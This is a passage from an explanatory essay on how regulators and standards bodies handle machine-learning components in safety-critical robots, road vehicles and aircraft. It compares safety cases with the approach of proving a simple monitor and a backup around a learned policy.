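The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations apply in stages. As adopted, it requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs and to tell users how accurate the system is and when it may fail. The information given to users is closer to what Lee and See mean by specificity than to an explanation of the network's weights. Telling users that a robot arm succeeds less often when the camera moves would be more useful than giving them a map of the network's neurons.

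The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) offers guidance on using AI in safety functions but does not provide certification. It divides AI into three classes: AI that existing functional-safety standards can handle, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known.

### Road vehicles and the safety case

Rules for road vehicles rely more on safety cases. A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. For a driverless car, the top claim might be that the car will not hit pedestrians at crossings more often than a careful driver would. Supporting claims cover detecting pedestrians, predicting their movements and braking in time. Tests, analysis or road data support each of these claims, and a reviewer can challenge any step of the argument.

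UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address without prescribing a technology or a passing score. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including its data and training. A manufacturer can use a learned planner under these documents but has to argue convincingly that it is safe.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, lets authorities approve automated lane keeping after they review the manufacturer's safety documents and test the vehicle on a track and on roads. The United States has traditionally let manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, while states such as California control permits for driverless operation. US regulators rely more on what happens after deployment, as when California barred Waymo from freeways.

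### Keep learning out of safety functions, or argue the case?

One position is that learned components should never be responsible for safety. Engineers would prove a monitor and a backup, and the policy could then be as complex as they liked. ASTM F3269 supports this approach, and its appendices include examples with a machine-learning autopilot and a neural network that adapts an unmanned aircraft's flight control. ASTM also expects the approach to speed up updates, because engineers can change the unproven function with little or no new approval. That would be a large advantage for robot policies, which developers retrain often.

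The monitor must be able to detect unsafe situations, which can be difficult. An altitude limit needs only a reliable altimeter, but a rule against hitting pedestrians needs a system that detects pedestrians, and the best such systems are neural networks. The backup can also be a problem. A tested LQR controller can take over the tipping body, but a humanoid on a slippery slope may have no conventional controller that does better than the learned one. In such cases, keeping learning out of safety functions could mean either not building the robot or using a worse controller.

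The other position is that regulators should accept a good enough argument about the learned component itself. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) works through such an argument, at the highest assurance level, for a system that helps align an aircraft with the runway. It uses the "overarching properties" approach, which replaces a fixed list of development steps with three claims: the engineers have defined the right behaviour, the system does what they defined, and anything else it does is harmless.

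For a neural network, the third claim is the hardest to establish. An engineer can remove unused code from a conventional program, but cannot identify the part of a network that causes behaviour nobody asked for. The study offers example arguments and requirements for a network trained by supervised learning, though by its own account the approach needs more work. It shows how someone might structure such a case, but it is not evidence that a regulator has accepted one.

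In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, one industry interviewee argues that certifying a neural network is less new than it looks, because engineers verify any function by its behaviour and its effect on safety. This is a good argument against banning a technology by name. But at the highest safety levels, engineers have never relied on behaviour alone, because they cannot run enough tests. They also inspect the code, and for a network they need something to replace that inspection, such as a formal proof or an exhaustive check.

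Safety cases can also fail. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire in 2006 and all 14 people on board died, a review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because those who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe. A safety case for a learned policy would involve more judgement and fewer established methods than one for the Nimrod, which had no neural networks, so the regulator would need access to the test data and reviewers who could challenge the case.

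For controllers, the restrictive position seems right wherever engineers can build a sound monitor and backup, as with an arm that can stop or a drone that can return to a conventional autopilot. It reduces performance somewhat, but it replaces an open question about a large network with smaller questions that engineers know how to answer. Perception systems and balancing robots need a safety case because too few workable designs would satisfy the restriction. Even under the restrictive position, engineers have to argue that the monitor's limits are correct and that the backup can recover from every state inside them, so regulators will have to judge such arguments either way.
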